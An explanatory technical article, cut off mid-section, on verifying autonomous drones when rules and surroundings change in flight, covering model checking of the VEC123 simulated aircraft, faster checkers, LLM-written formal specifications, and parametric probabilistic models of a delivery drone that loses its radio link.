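# Verifying autonomous drones in real time when their surroundings and rules change

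## What has to be verified when a drone decides for itself

An autonomous drone is an unmanned aircraft that is given a goal, such as delivering a parcel to an address, and works out for itself how to achieve it. Verification means checking whether the drone meets a stated set of requirements, and engineers normally finish it before the first flight. But the drone's surroundings and the rules it has to obey keep changing after take-off, so a result that was correct on the ground may no longer apply.

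### What the aircraft decides

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone makes some decisions for itself in flight. It carries up to 5 pounds at up to 73 mph (about 33 metres per second), within roughly 7.5 miles of its base. According to *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, an article in the aviation magazine FLYING, Amazon designed it to break off a flight and land when it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, or in rare cases when several systems fail. It switches from forward to vertical flight and scans for a clear landing spot. The software therefore decides whether to continue the delivery and where to land. On other drones, the software also picks the route, diverts to another landing site or steers around an approaching aircraft, sometimes before any person could approve the choice.

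Researchers do not agree on where automation ends and autonomy begins. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, lists some common features of autonomy: independent decisions in pursuit of a goal, little human intervention, and a complex and unpredictable environment. By that standard, a factory robot that needs no operator may still be merely automated, because its makers control everything it can encounter.

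US aviation bodies speak of "increasingly autonomous" systems without specifying where autonomy begins. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) applies the phrase to a spectrum from today's autopilots and remotely piloted drones to aircraft that need no pilot. NASA's usage is just as broad. Brat, Davies and colleagues (2016), in *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation*, expect virtually every component of the national airspace to become increasingly autonomous, and NASA's contractors Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, extend the term to airliners with smaller crews. One can therefore learn little from the label alone about how much a particular aircraft decides. The National Research Council more helpfully lists the jobs that pass to the machine once nobody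 supervises a flight continuously: detecting and avoiding traffic, monitoring performance, recognising failures, and choosing what to do in a contingency.

### Context, rules and policy

Whether a manoeuvre is acceptable depends on the *operating context* and the *permission rules*. The operating context consists of the airspace, traffic, weather, radio link, people below and state of the aircraft. The permission rules define what the drone may do in that context, and come from the law, air traffic services, the operator or the mission. The drone's *decision policy* is its mapping from situations to actions, whether a programmer wrote it, an algorithm computed it or a neural network learned it. Permission rules and decision policies are easy to confuse because people call both "policies".

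*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows the difference between a permission rule and a decision policy. A delivery drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection, and it must land where it is if the connection drops. This is a permission rule, which the drone cannot change. A forced landing could hit a delivery robot moving on the ground, so the drone's designer wants it to choose its path in a way that keeps the probability of this low. That way of choosing is the decision policy. If an authority replaced the rule with, say, "return to base", the policy would stay the same and would still be designed for the old rule.

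The same example shows that risk also depends on the operating context. The signal seldom fails in a suburb but fails more often among a city's concrete buildings. The drone therefore makes more forced landings in the city, which raises the risk to the robot even though the rule and the policy are unchanged.

Leahy and colleagues also count legal, ethical and social expectations as part of "context". That suits their broader purpose, but it blurs the difference between a physical obstacle, such as a crane, and a legal restriction, which need different repairs.

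### How a check works, and why it grows

A *property* is a precise statement about behaviour that a check can confirm or refute. "The drone flies safely" is too vague to check, but "the drone is never inside a closed zone" is a property. Many useful properties are prohibitions like this one. Participants in the NASA workshop that Brat and colleagues describe repeatedly advised verifying what a system must not do, since nobody can evaluate every condition before deployment.

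Engineers often write properties in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The landing rule above might become "always, if the link is down, then eventually the drone is on the ground". The wording needs care because "eventually" sets no deadline, so a drone that flies on for an hour and then lands would satisfy the formula. The formula also doesn't specify where the drone must land. Some tools let engineers avoid writing the notation. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes one called FRET, which translates a restricted, structured English into temporal logic.

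The check also needs a *model*, a simplified description of the drone and its surroundings. A *state* of the model is one set of values for all the facts in it. *Model checking* is an automatic search through every state the model can reach, to see whether the property holds.

Take a toy drone with three yes/no facts: whether the radio link works, whether the zone ahead is open, and whether the drone is inside that zone. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Suppose two permission rules apply. A drone inside a closed zone must leave it, and a drone without a link must land where it is. The model checker starts from an ordinary state, with the link working, the zone open and the drone outside, and follows every step the model permits. One of the sequences it reaches goes like this:

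1. The drone enters the open zone.
2. The zone closes.
3. The link fails before the drone has left.

The drone must now both leave and stay. If the link never comes back, no decision policy can satisfy both rules from that state. Engineers call a sequence of events that leads to such a conflict a counterexample, and it is often more useful to them than a bare "no" because it shows how the conflict arises. They could forbid the drone to enter the zone, or ask whoever made the rules which one takes priority, since the model checker can't determine that.

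With eight states, a careful person could have found the conflict by hand. Ten more yes/no facts, such as whether the battery is low, the crosswind is strong or an aircraft is nearby, bring the total to 2¹³ = 8,192 states. Each further yes/no fact doubles the number, so thirty facts allow more than a billion states. A quantity with a hundred possible values, such as battery charge in per cent, multiplies the total by a hundred. This multiplication is called the *state space explosion*. It also occurs in fleets, where two drones with 13 facts each have about 67 million joint states. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for civilian drones, lists exponential growth with fleet size among the obstacles to building reliable fleets. Good tools exploit the fact that some combinations are unreachable, but an exhaustive check of realistic decision software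 can still take hours or days.

### What a change does to a finished proof

A successful check of a model supports conclusions about the real aircraft only as far as the model resembles it. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, have a compact way of showing where that resemblance can fail. They write a verification result as

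S, D ⊨ R

where S is the specification of the software, D is the set of assumptions about the world, and R is the requirements. The symbol between them means that R holds whenever S and D do. For a drone, S covers the decision policy and the rest of the program, D describes the operating context, and R includes the permission rules. Calinescu and colleagues point out that software can fail its users after release because the running program does not match S, because the world departs from D, or because R is no longer what people want. A change after approval can strike at any of the three.

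**A changed fact** makes D false. The reasoning is still valid, but it rests on a premise that no longer holds. On 1 October 2025 two MK30s flew into a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* gives a timeline drawn from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00, and the first drone struck it at 09:49. The second hit while the operator was still looking into the first strike. FLYING gives the first drone's planned altitude as about 200 feet and the boom's reach as about 300. Because the crane had been up for about two hours, a faster checking method would probably have made no difference. Information about the crane seems not to have reached anything that could act on it in time.

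**A changed rule** replaces R. The program and the assumptions may still be valid, and the old proof is still correct, but it shows only that the program meets the old requirement. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to yield to drones. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version was still under review, four days before the statutory deadline. If the rule takes effect as proposed, a property such as "the drone gives way to every crewed aircraft" will no longer match the law, even if the software and the traffic have not changed.

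**A changed program** means that S describes software that is no longer flying. In December 2024, two MK30s crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, during tests of a software upgrade. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record, gives the probable cause of one crash as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. FLYING notes that Bloomberg had named rain on the sensors as the cause, but the NTSB found no rain in the area that day. Rain would have been a changed fact, leading engineers to review their assumptions about weather, whereas the NTSB pointed to a changed program, which leads them to review their code.

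A program can also change without anyone installing an update. The National Research Council calls systems "adaptive" if they learn from experience, so that their response to the same inputs varies over time. If a drone learns in flight, S changes as it flies. Brat and colleagues wrote in 2016 that certification standards did not deal adequately with learning systems. Ten years later, Butler and colleagues still describe traditional testing as infeasible for millions of vehicles whose AI models are continuously updated.

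A proof can survive some changes. If D allowed for any wind up to 10 metres per second, the proof still holds when the wind rises from 3 to 8. If an authority lifts a restriction, a drone that provably respected it still complies. Designers can also turn some rule changes into changes of fact. In the toy model, the rule "leave a closed zone" stayed the same while the fact "the zone is open" changed, and the checker had already explored both values of that fact. This approach handles closures that designers foresaw but not a new kind of obligation, and each possibility they add to the model multiplies the states the checker has to search.

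### How much time there is

The changes that matter differ in speed by a factor of many millions. The National Research Council gives the example of a digital flight control system that runs 30 decision cycles per second, while it says airspace rules change only after "extensive deliberation and consensus". Most of the other figures below are rough orders of magnitude.

| What changes | Typical time scale | Kind of change |
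|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's own motion, in the control loop | about 1/30 second | fact |
| Radio link | under a second to lose it | fact |
| Nearby traffic | seconds to tens of seconds | fact |
| A mission order from the operator | seconds to minutes | rule |
| An airspace closure | minutes, sometimes with no warning | rule, or fact if the model includes it |
| A new obstacle such as a crane | half an hour or more | fact |
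| A software update | days to months, between flights | program |
| National operating rules | years | rule |

An exhaustive check that takes a day is adequate for the bottom two rows. For most of the others, it helps only if someone ran it beforehand and it covered the case that has now come up.

The requirement behind this is simple to state. Noticing the change, re-checking the drone's behaviour and carrying out the resulting manoeuvre must together take less time than remains before the change matters:

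t(notice) + t(re-check) + t(manoeuvre) < t(remaining)

Calinescu and colleagues likewise write that faster verification techniques are justified when ordinary ones take longer than the time available to react. The times on the left must be worst cases, so a method that usually answers in two seconds but occasionally needs two minutes counts as a two-minute method.

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second when an authority closes a zone whose edge lies 900 metres ahead. The drone will reach the edge in 900 / 15 = 60 seconds. If it needs 10 seconds to turn away, at most 50 seconds remain for the notice to reach the drone, for the software to recognise that the planned route crosses the zone, and for some method to find an alternative and establish that it is acceptable. If the notice takes 20 seconds to arrive, 30 are left. If the first alternative fails its check because it would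 cross a crowd or drain the battery, the second has to be found and checked within the same 30 seconds. A check that took an hour would finish after the drone had flown 54 kilometres. At the MK30's top speed, the drone would reach the edge in about 27 seconds, leaving 17 after subtracting the time needed to turn.

A drone that can hover can extend the time limit by stopping short of the zone and waiting for the answer. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle. But waiting drains the battery, and other traffic may need the same airspace. Holding position is also a manoeuvre, so somebody has to have established before the closure that the drone can do it safely there.

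## A simulated aircraft checked against the rules of the air

In the closed-zone example, the drone had at most 50 seconds to receive the notice, find another route and check it. Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) built a simulated unmanned aircraft, wrote 23 properties for its decision software and checked them by exhaustive search. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* gives the running times of two of these checks, which can be compared with the 50-second limit. The researchers wanted evidence to show a regulator before the first flight, so they were not aiming for speed, but the times still give an idea of how long it would take to repeat such a check in the air.

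### The program in command

The simulated aircraft, VEC123, has two layers of control software. A flight control system controls the engine and control surfaces. Above it, a program called the Executive decides when to taxi, take off and turn away from another aircraft, and what to request from air traffic control.

Webster and colleagues wrote the Executive as a *rational agent*, a program organised around beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in a database, such as "altitude 1,000 feet". A goal is something the program is meant to bring about, such as a completed mission. A plan is a rule of the form

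event : guard ← deeds

When the event occurs and the guard is true of the current beliefs and goals, the program carries out the deeds. For example, when the mission goal has just appeared, one plan sends a message to open the connection to the simulator if the flight phase is unknown and there is no connection yet. Together, the plans make up VEC123's decision policy. The team points out that "belief" and "goal" are metaphors. They are useful because an engineer can trace any decision back to the plan and the beliefs that produced it.

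The Executive gets its information from seven subsystems: the air traffic control radio, a detect-and-avoid sensor, a service that reports weather and closed airspace, the fuel system, navigation, the route planner and a monitor of the aircraft's health. It *polls* them, querying each one in turn instead of letting them interrupt. Polling protects the Executive from a flood of messages and reduces the number of states a checker has to explore. But a notice of closed airspace has to wait until the Executive next polls the right subsystem, and that wait counts towards t(notice).

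### What the properties require

Eight of the 23 properties come from the Rules of the Air, which are part of UK aviation law. The other fifteen express airmanship, meaning what a competent pilot does without a written rule, and the team derived them from interviews with experts. The set is less varied than its size suggests, because three rules about avoiding collisions translate into the same formula and seven of the airmanship properties only require the Executive to keep polling a subsystem.

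Two examples show what such a property covers. In the formulas, □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", ⇒ means "implies" and B marks a belief of the Executive. The first is part of the rule about clearances:

□ ( B(taxiing) ⇒ B(taxi clearance given) )

The formula requires that the Executive never believe it is taxiing unless it also believes it has clearance to taxi. Both beliefs are database entries. Meeting this requirement keeps a real aircraft from taxiing without clearance only if the radio subsystem reports clearances correctly and the flight control system carries out the Executive's orders. Webster and colleagues list such assumptions under most of the properties, and for these checks they also assume that the sensors are always accurate.

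The second example, slightly simplified, concerns closed airspace:

□ ( B(airspace notice received) ⇒ ◇ B(diversion route in effect) )

Whenever the Executive has received a notice from a flight information service, it must eventually believe that it has put a diversion into effect. The position, radius and height of the affected airspace are variables in the formula, so each closure does not need a new proof. However, the proof assumes that the route planner returns a valid route, and someone or something still has to establish that during the flight.

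As in the landing rule, "eventually" sets no deadline, so an Executive that diverted long after entering the closed zone would satisfy the property. The team also checked a stronger version, in which the Executive must request a diversion, receive one from the planner and then order the planner to carry it out. This version fixes the order of the steps but still sets no deadline for any of them. A deadline would require a different operator, such as ◇≤5s for "within five seconds", and a model that includes the time taken by polling and route planning. Webster and colleagues name UPPAAL and PRISM as model checkers that can handle time limits, but leave that work for the future. Even a successful check of all 23 properties would therefore not establish that the aircraft can leave a closing zone in time.

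### How Agent JPF explores the program

The team checked the Executive with Agent JPF, a program model checker built on Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. The Executive's plans run on an interpreter written in Java. Agent JPF runs the interpreter inside a special virtual machine, which can save the condition of the whole program and return to it later. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, describe the machinery in detail. In outline, it works like this:

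1. Agent JPF starts the Executive with its initial beliefs and goals, connected to a Java stand-in for the outside world.
2. It runs the program until more than one thing could happen next. The sensor might or might not report an intruder, for example, or two threads of the program might run in either order.
3. It gives this state a number, records which of the facts named in the property are true there, and saves a point to return to.
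4. It follows one of the possible branches. If the branch leads to a state it has already explored, it does not explore that state again.
5. It goes back to the saved point and takes the next branch, until no branches are left.
6. Meanwhile it compares the growing graph of states with the property. If it finds a path that breaks the property, it stops and prints that path as a counterexample. If it runs out of branches without finding one, the property holds.

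A single state can violate an "always" property, but the checker has to look at whole paths for an "eventually" property, which fails only if a path ends or loops forever without the required event.

This method is appealing because its result applies to the program itself. With an ordinary model checker, engineers first describe the program in a separate model, and the description may be wrong. But to get from one state to the next, Agent JPF must run the interpreter one Java instruction at a time, inside a virtual machine that itself runs on another virtual machine. Dennis and colleagues identify this step as the main reason the tool is slow.

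### Two hours for 365 states

One of the airmanship properties requires the Executive to eventually delete every fuel reading it stores. Each reading from the fuel system adds a belief to the Executive's database. If an old one remains, the Executive has two fuel levels to choose from and might approve a route that needs more fuel than the aircraft has.

Agent JPF found a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 new states. The trace ended with the aircraft parked at Sumburgh airport after its flight, with the program still storing a fuel belief it should have deleted. The engineers determined that the program received a fuel reading at three points but deleted one at only two. The deletion was missing from the planning of the first taxi, and adding one instruction to one plan fixed the error. Trials in a flight simulator had not exposed it because the simulated aircraft always carried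 enough fuel.

The team then checked the repaired program against the same property. This time the search took 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds and covered 365 new states:

7,126 seconds ÷ 365 states ≈ 20 seconds per state

23 properties × 7,126 seconds ≈ 45 hours

The second line is only an illustration. Webster and colleagues print full logs for just these two runs, and the other properties may have taken much more or much less time. The checks are also independent, so 23 computers could run them in parallel, and the total time would be that of the slowest check.

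At 20 seconds per state, the 50 seconds available in the closed-zone example would be enough for two states. The failed check was much quicker because Agent JPF could stop at the first violation, whereas it must search every branch to confirm that a property holds. A drone needs that confirmation to get a new manoeuvre approved, so the longer time is the relevant one, though even the shorter one is almost seven times the 50 seconds available.

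### The 500-foot rule

The Rules of the Air forbid an aircraft to fly within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and Webster and colleagues apply the same distance to other aircraft. Their first version of the rule requires the Executive to eventually begin an avoidance manoeuvre after the sensor raises a 500-foot alert. Meeting this requirement does not show that the aircraft stays 500 feet away. Their model contains the messages that pass between the subsystems, but no positions or distances.

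The team therefore built a second model with positions, headings and speeds, and cut the Executive down to the plans it needs for avoiding another aircraft. In this model an intruder flies head-on towards VEC123. When the intruder comes within sensor range, the Executive orders a right turn, and once the intruder is out of range again, VEC123 turns left to resume its course. The new property is that the two aircraft are always at least 500 feet apart. Agent JPF checked it for every sensor range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps, and it held in all 1,001 cases.

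When the same encounter was run in a detailed flight simulator with the sensor range at 20,000 feet, the closest approach was only 820 feet, compared with 1,129 feet in the model. The team suspected that the way the aircraft turned caused the difference. In the model, VEC123 changed heading instantly, while the simulated aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second. When they added that turn rate to the model, the closest approach fell to 929 feet, and the property still held for all the sensor ranges. Webster and colleagues suggest that the remaining 109-foot difference may be partly due to the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which they did not model.

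All three distances satisfy a 500-foot rule, so the mistake did no harm here. But the first model erred on the unsafe side by overstating the distance. Under a 1,000-foot rule, it would have passed and the simulated aircraft would have failed, and nothing in the checker's output would have shown the problem.

A change in the operating context can have the same effect as the engineers' original mistake. The turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second came from recordings of one simulated aircraft in one manoeuvre. If ice, a heavier load or a damaged control surface made the aircraft turn more slowly, the model and the result obtained from it would both be wrong. Running Agent JPF again would not help until somebody measured the new turn rate and put it into the model.

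Making a model more detailed does not always make the check stronger. If the sensor is a single yes/no value in the model, the checker can try both values and so cover everything the Executive might do in response. In a model with realistic flight paths, there may be no intruder that approaches head-on, and then the checker never explores the avoidance manoeuvre. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail. A detailed model can also vary more quantities, but this multiplies the number of cases. Ten intruder speeds and 36 headings, combined with the 1,001 sensor ranges, would make 360,360 cases.

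### Checkers that finish in seconds

Model checking can take much less time than the two-hour proof. Webster and colleagues write that ordinary model checkers take seconds, while program model checkers can take minutes, hours or even days. Dennis and colleagues used Agent JPF to check agent programs for a simpler unmanned aircraft, with 22 plans divided between the aircraft and air traffic control. One version had 343 states, almost as many as the repaired Executive, but the check took 13 seconds. The computers and the properties were different, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of more than 500. The amount of code that runs between one state and the next probably matters more than the number of states.

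Dennis and colleagues mainly wanted to divide the work between two tools. Agent JPF runs the program and writes out the graph of states, and a faster model checker then tests the property on that graph. On a program that coordinates four satellites in formation, Agent JPF took 11 to 22 minutes to produce the graph, depending on the property. SPIN, the faster checker, then took 4 to 24 seconds. The total time for a single property was about the same as with Agent JPF alone, but several properties can share one graph, so each additional one takes only seconds. In another test, they exported small models of an unmanned aircraft, with 16 to 408 states, to PRISM, which can also calculate probabilities. Agent JPF built these graphs in 1 to 19 seconds, and PRISM checked each in 1.3 seconds.

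This looks promising for rules that change in flight, since the slow part could be done on the ground. But for each state, the graph records only the facts that somebody listed beforehand. If a new permission rule depends on an unlisted fact, such as whether there is a school below, Agent JPF has to run the whole program again.

In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet studied the decision policy of a real drone, a DJI Matrice 100 that inspects pylons. The policy is in effect a large table. It has 16 inputs, such as battery state and radio link quality, with 221,184 possible combinations, and it assigns each combination some of 17 actions, such as taking off or notifying the operator. Instead of using a program model checker, they compressed the table into logical formulas, translated it for five model checkers of other kinds and gave each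 20 minutes per property. They also tried a simplified policy with only 64 combinations.

| Model checker | How it searches | Time per property, small policy | Time per property, full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuSMV | whole sets of states at once | about 0.01 s | 0.02 to 0.6 s |
| Alloy | counterexamples of up to 50 steps | 0.4 to 0.6 s | 1 to 4 s |
| TLC | state by state | 1.1 to 1.4 s | none proved in 20 min |
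| ProB | state by state | 1.6 to 31 s | none proved in 20 min |
| SPIN | state by state | 0.5 s for one property, two not proved | none proved in 20 min |

NuSMV proved all four properties of the full policy, including "the drone never flies without permission", in a total of about 1.2 seconds on a desktop computer, which would fit easily into 50 seconds. It is fast because it uses a compact diagram to represent many states together instead of listing them individually. Alloy's results are weaker than they look, because it would miss any counterexample longer than 50 steps. TLC took about a second per property on the small policy but did not finish checking any property on the full policy, so speed on a small example is not a reliable guide to speed on a larger one.

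Exhaustive checking is therefore too slow to use in flight for the Executive, but not for the pylon drone. The 1.2 seconds do not include the work of preparing the check, however. Dinh and Holvoet began checking each property without any assumptions about the outside world. Whenever a model checker found a counterexample that pointed to a missing assumption, they added the assumption by hand and tried again, until the property held. One of the assumptions they list is that the radio link never fails completely. Without a link, the drone cannot notify its operator of a low battery, as another of the four properties requires. If the link does fail completely during a flight, the proof no longer applies.

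*Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (Humphrey and Muñoz, 2024) shows more clearly how much work a hand-built model can take. It studies ICAROUS, a NASA prototype for autonomous drones whose monitors have also flown on research aircraft. Humphrey and Muñoz wanted to know why a routine that should start the flight plan after take-off never ran. They translated three components by hand into SPIN's modelling language, fixed the length of the flight plan and left out the component that watches for other traffic. Checking the model with SPIN showed that the software looped after take-off because no part of it ever set the mission phase to "flight". Correcting this made the routine start repeatedly, and correcting that exposed a final step that the software skipped. The fourth version of the model satisfied the properties they had written.

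Humphrey and Muñoz give no running times, but they report where SPIN reached its limits. It could prove that the drone reaches waypoint 4 before waypoint 5. When they extended the property to all the waypoints, SPIN could not finish, even with much more memory and a deeper search. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of temporal operators in the property, so making a rule slightly longer can turn a quick check into one that doesn't finish. When they transferred their corrections to the real code, it passed 43 of 44 tests. The failed test involved the traffic component they had left out of the model.

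### What faster computers and AI can contribute

The two-hour figure for proving the fuel property is from September 2012, and computers are faster now. A computer would have to be about 143 times as fast to finish the proof in 50 seconds. That may be achievable, especially if the check runs in a data centre linked to the drone. But because of the state space explosion, adding about seven yes/no facts could cancel that gain.

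Abstraction can achieve much larger gains, as it did with NuSMV and the pylon drone, but someone then has to show that the abstract model corresponds to the program and to the physical aircraft. The failed ICAROUS test and the missing 309 feet both resulted from real-world factors that the engineers had left out. For certified aircraft, regulators also expect evidence that the checking tools are reliable. Dennis and colleagues note that exporting a model to SPIN would require developers to provide this evidence for a second tool.

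Language models could take over much of the writing. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes an approach in which a language model generates a program, a NuSMV model of the program and a mapping between the two from a plain description. If this worked reliably, engineers could produce a new abstract model each time the program changed. In one early study in the review, the models that GPT-4 wrote never compiled on the first attempt, and the researchers had to correct them by hand.

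Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested 30 language models on TLA+, the modelling language that TLC reads. With the most successful kind of prompt, 8.6% of the attempts by 25 openly available models passed TLC, though the best of them passed with 53.8% of its attempts. These scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now because the models date from 2025 or earlier, the five commercial models never received the most successful kind of prompt, and some of the zero scores came from file errors in the test set-up.

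Writing the properties is a separate task, and mistakes in it are harder to notice. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o, now an old model, on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model recognised 98.5% of the basic facts but often combined them wrongly. In one case it treated "unless" as "not", although the requirement meant "until this happens". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, got better results by giving the language model a dictionary of technical terms and a fixed sentence template, and leaving the last step of the translation to ordinary software. On 79 requirements for spacecraft control, 85% of the properties their system produced were correct, and it found 88% of those it should have. At that rate, three or four of VEC123's 23 properties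 would be wrong.

A model checker can catch some of these errors. In *UPPAAi* (2026), an extension of UPPAAL, a language model proposes models with clocks and the properties to test on them, and the program accepts a claim only after UPPAAL has analysed it. UPPAAL can express deadlines, so a tool like this could help add the one missing from VEC123's diversion property. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same division of labour for autonomous systems in general. It also warns that a generated specification can be consistent and still miss what was intended. The diversion property has this flaw, although humans wrote it. It is well formed and the Executive satisfies it, but it does not require prompt action on a closure notice, which is expected of a pilot. Finding the omission requires comparing the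 formula with the purpose of the rule, and a model checker has access only to the formula.

Even if an AI system translates a new permission rule correctly within a few seconds and someone has already validated the model of the aircraft, it is hard to predict how long the check will take. NuSMV might need half a second, or the new rule might be one of those on which the search does not finish. The operator can set a limit of, say, 20 seconds, but an unfinished check is not an approval. If time ran out, the drone would have to fall back on a manoeuvre that engineers had checked before the flight, such as hovering short of the zone.

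## A delivery drone that may lose its radio link

Besides preparing a fallback manoeuvre, engineers can do some of the verification before a flight. If they know which quantity will change but not its new value, they can leave it in the model as a symbol, do the slow part of this work on the ground, and have the drone fill in the measured value during the flight. This approach suits a delivery drone that must land where it is when its radio link drops, because the drone's risk depends largely on one such quantity, the probability of losing the link.

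Verifying this drone also requires finding how probable a collision is, which Agent JPF's yes-or-no answers don't show. The link can fail at any moment, including when the ground robot is underneath, so "the drone never lands on the robot" is false in almost any street the two share. A yes-or-no model checker will report a violation there, however unlikely a collision is.

### Choices and chances

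A *Markov decision process* is a model that separates what the drone chooses from what happens to it by chance. Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues define it in *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems* as having a finite set of states, an initial state and, for each state, one or more probability distributions over the next state. At each step, the drone's decision policy picks an action, which selects one of the distributions, and the next state is then drawn at random from that distribution. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as the charge already used.

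Suppose the drone is one cell away from its customer. It can fly over a street, where the robot spends 30% of its time, or over a park, where the robot spends 5% of its time. The link fails with probability 0.2 on either route. The probability of landing on the robot is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 over the street and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 over the park. Under the best policy, the drone flies over the park and succeeds with probability 0.99.

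For a drone further away, the model checker works backwards from the goal with the equation

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) is the highest achievable probability of success from state s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 after a crash. The checker repeatedly updates V for every state from the values of its neighbours, until the numbers almost stop changing. This procedure, called *value iteration*, also yields the best policy, which is to take the action that gives the maximum in each state.

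If the engineers have already fixed the policy, each state has a single distribution over next states, and the model is a *Markov chain*, which is much easier to analyse.

### No crash until the goal

Bakirtzis and colleagues model the neighbourhood as a grid whose cells are road junctions. The model has one module for the drone's movement, one for the robot's and one for the link. The robot moves at random, since the drone's designer may know nothing about its software. In each step, the drone loses its link with probability p1 and lands where it is. It then stays on the ground until the link returns, which happens with probability p2 per step. The property is

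¬Crash U Goal

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Crash is true when the drone is on the ground in the same cell as the robot. The formula requires the drone to reach the goal without a crash on the way. This is stricter than "never crash", which a drone could satisfy by staying at its base.

The second probability, p2, matters because a grounded drone is an obstacle. If p2 is 0.5, the drone stays down for two steps on average. If p2 is 0.1, it stays down for ten, and the robot has more chances to run into it.

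Bakirtzis and colleagues left p1 and p2 as symbols, which makes the model a *parametric* Markov decision process. They then used Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, to compute the best policy and its probability of success for a range of values. When they assumed p1 and p2 were equal, the drone succeeded at least about 93% of the time.

The assumption that p1 and p2 are equal is odd. The argument for it is that both probabilities depend on signal strength, but a weak signal should make the link easier to lose and harder to regain, so p1 should rise as p2 falls. Bakirtzis and colleagues present the assumption as a designer's first guess, and they recompute the results with two separate parameters in case tests show that the values differ.

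The 93% figure also holds only if the drone uses the best policy for the actual value of p1. A drone that flies in a city with a policy computed for a suburb may do worse. Even 93% would be far too low for a real service. As long as p2 is above zero, a grounded drone eventually takes off again, so nearly all the failures in this model should be collisions with the robot. At the worst parameter value, that would be about 70 collisions in every thousand deliveries. The example demonstrates a method and is not an estimate of how safe delivery drones are.

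A designer can use such results to limit the operating context. Bakirtzis and colleagues give the example of requiring p1 to be at most 0.15. The design might meet this limit in a suburb but not among concrete buildings, where the operator would need a more reliable radio or extra signal towers.

Bakirtzis and colleagues also describe a city with roofs on which the drone may land. The drone flies from roof to roof, crosses a street only when it is safe, and otherwise waits on a roof. They say this policy succeeds whatever the values of p1 and p2. That can't be literally true if p2 is zero, because a drone whose link never returned would stay on its roof and never deliver the parcel. But if the link does eventually return, the designer no longer needs to know how often it fails. The designer needs a map of suitable roofs instead, and roofs change much more slowly than radio reception. The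 drawback is that the drone may wait a very long time, and they suggest adding its battery charge to the model.

### An approval that can be revised

The three settings lead to different decisions about the same aircraft. *Dynamic certification* builds on this by having an authority approve a set of pairs, each a use and a context, and revise the set as evidence comes in, rather than approve the drone once and for all. The set might include "parcel delivery in the suburb" from the start, exclude "parcel delivery in the city", and later add "parcel delivery in the city, landing only on listed roofs".

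Bakirtzis and colleagues propose three stages of testing:

- **Early-phase testing** takes place in a laboratory or on a computer. The grid model belongs here, and it can expose problems such as cells in which the drone gets stuck.
- **Transitional testing** puts the drone into the real world under close control, for example in a large industrial park with little public traffic. The testers look for difficult conditions on purpose, because they want to find where the drone stops working properly.
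- **Confirmatory testing** is supervised operation within the approved pairs. It measures reliability and also shows whether the drone's idea of success matches that of its users.

The stages can run in either direction. If measurements in the industrial park show that p1 and p2 differ, the designer goes back to the grid model and computes the results again. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this process to how the US Food and Drug Administration allows a drug first for limited, supervised use and later for wider use, though they add that the drug procedures could not carry over directly to software.

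Revising the set of pairs in this way would take weeks or months, which is too slow to handle a change during a flight. While in the air, a drone only has to work out whether it is still inside one of the approved pairs. It can tell a suburb from a city using a map and its position. The condition "p1 is at most 0.15" is harder to check, because no instrument measures p1 directly.

### One formula for every value of p

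*Parametric model checking* means analysing a model whose probabilities are symbols, so the result is a formula instead of a number. A smaller version of the delivery example is simple enough to work through by hand.

The drone follows a fixed route of ten cells. In each cell, it loses its link with probability p and has to land. The robot is underneath with probability 0.1. If the robot isn't there, the drone waits for the link to return and flies on to the next cell. For now, we assume that the robot never arrives while the drone is waiting and that what happens in one cell doesn't affect the next.

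The standard way of getting from such a model to a formula is *state elimination*. Gainer, Hahn and Schewe (2018), in *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains*, give the rule for removing a state e. For every state a that leads into e and every state b that e leads to,

P(a, b) becomes P(a, b) + P(a, e) × 1/(1 − P(e, e)) × P(e, b)

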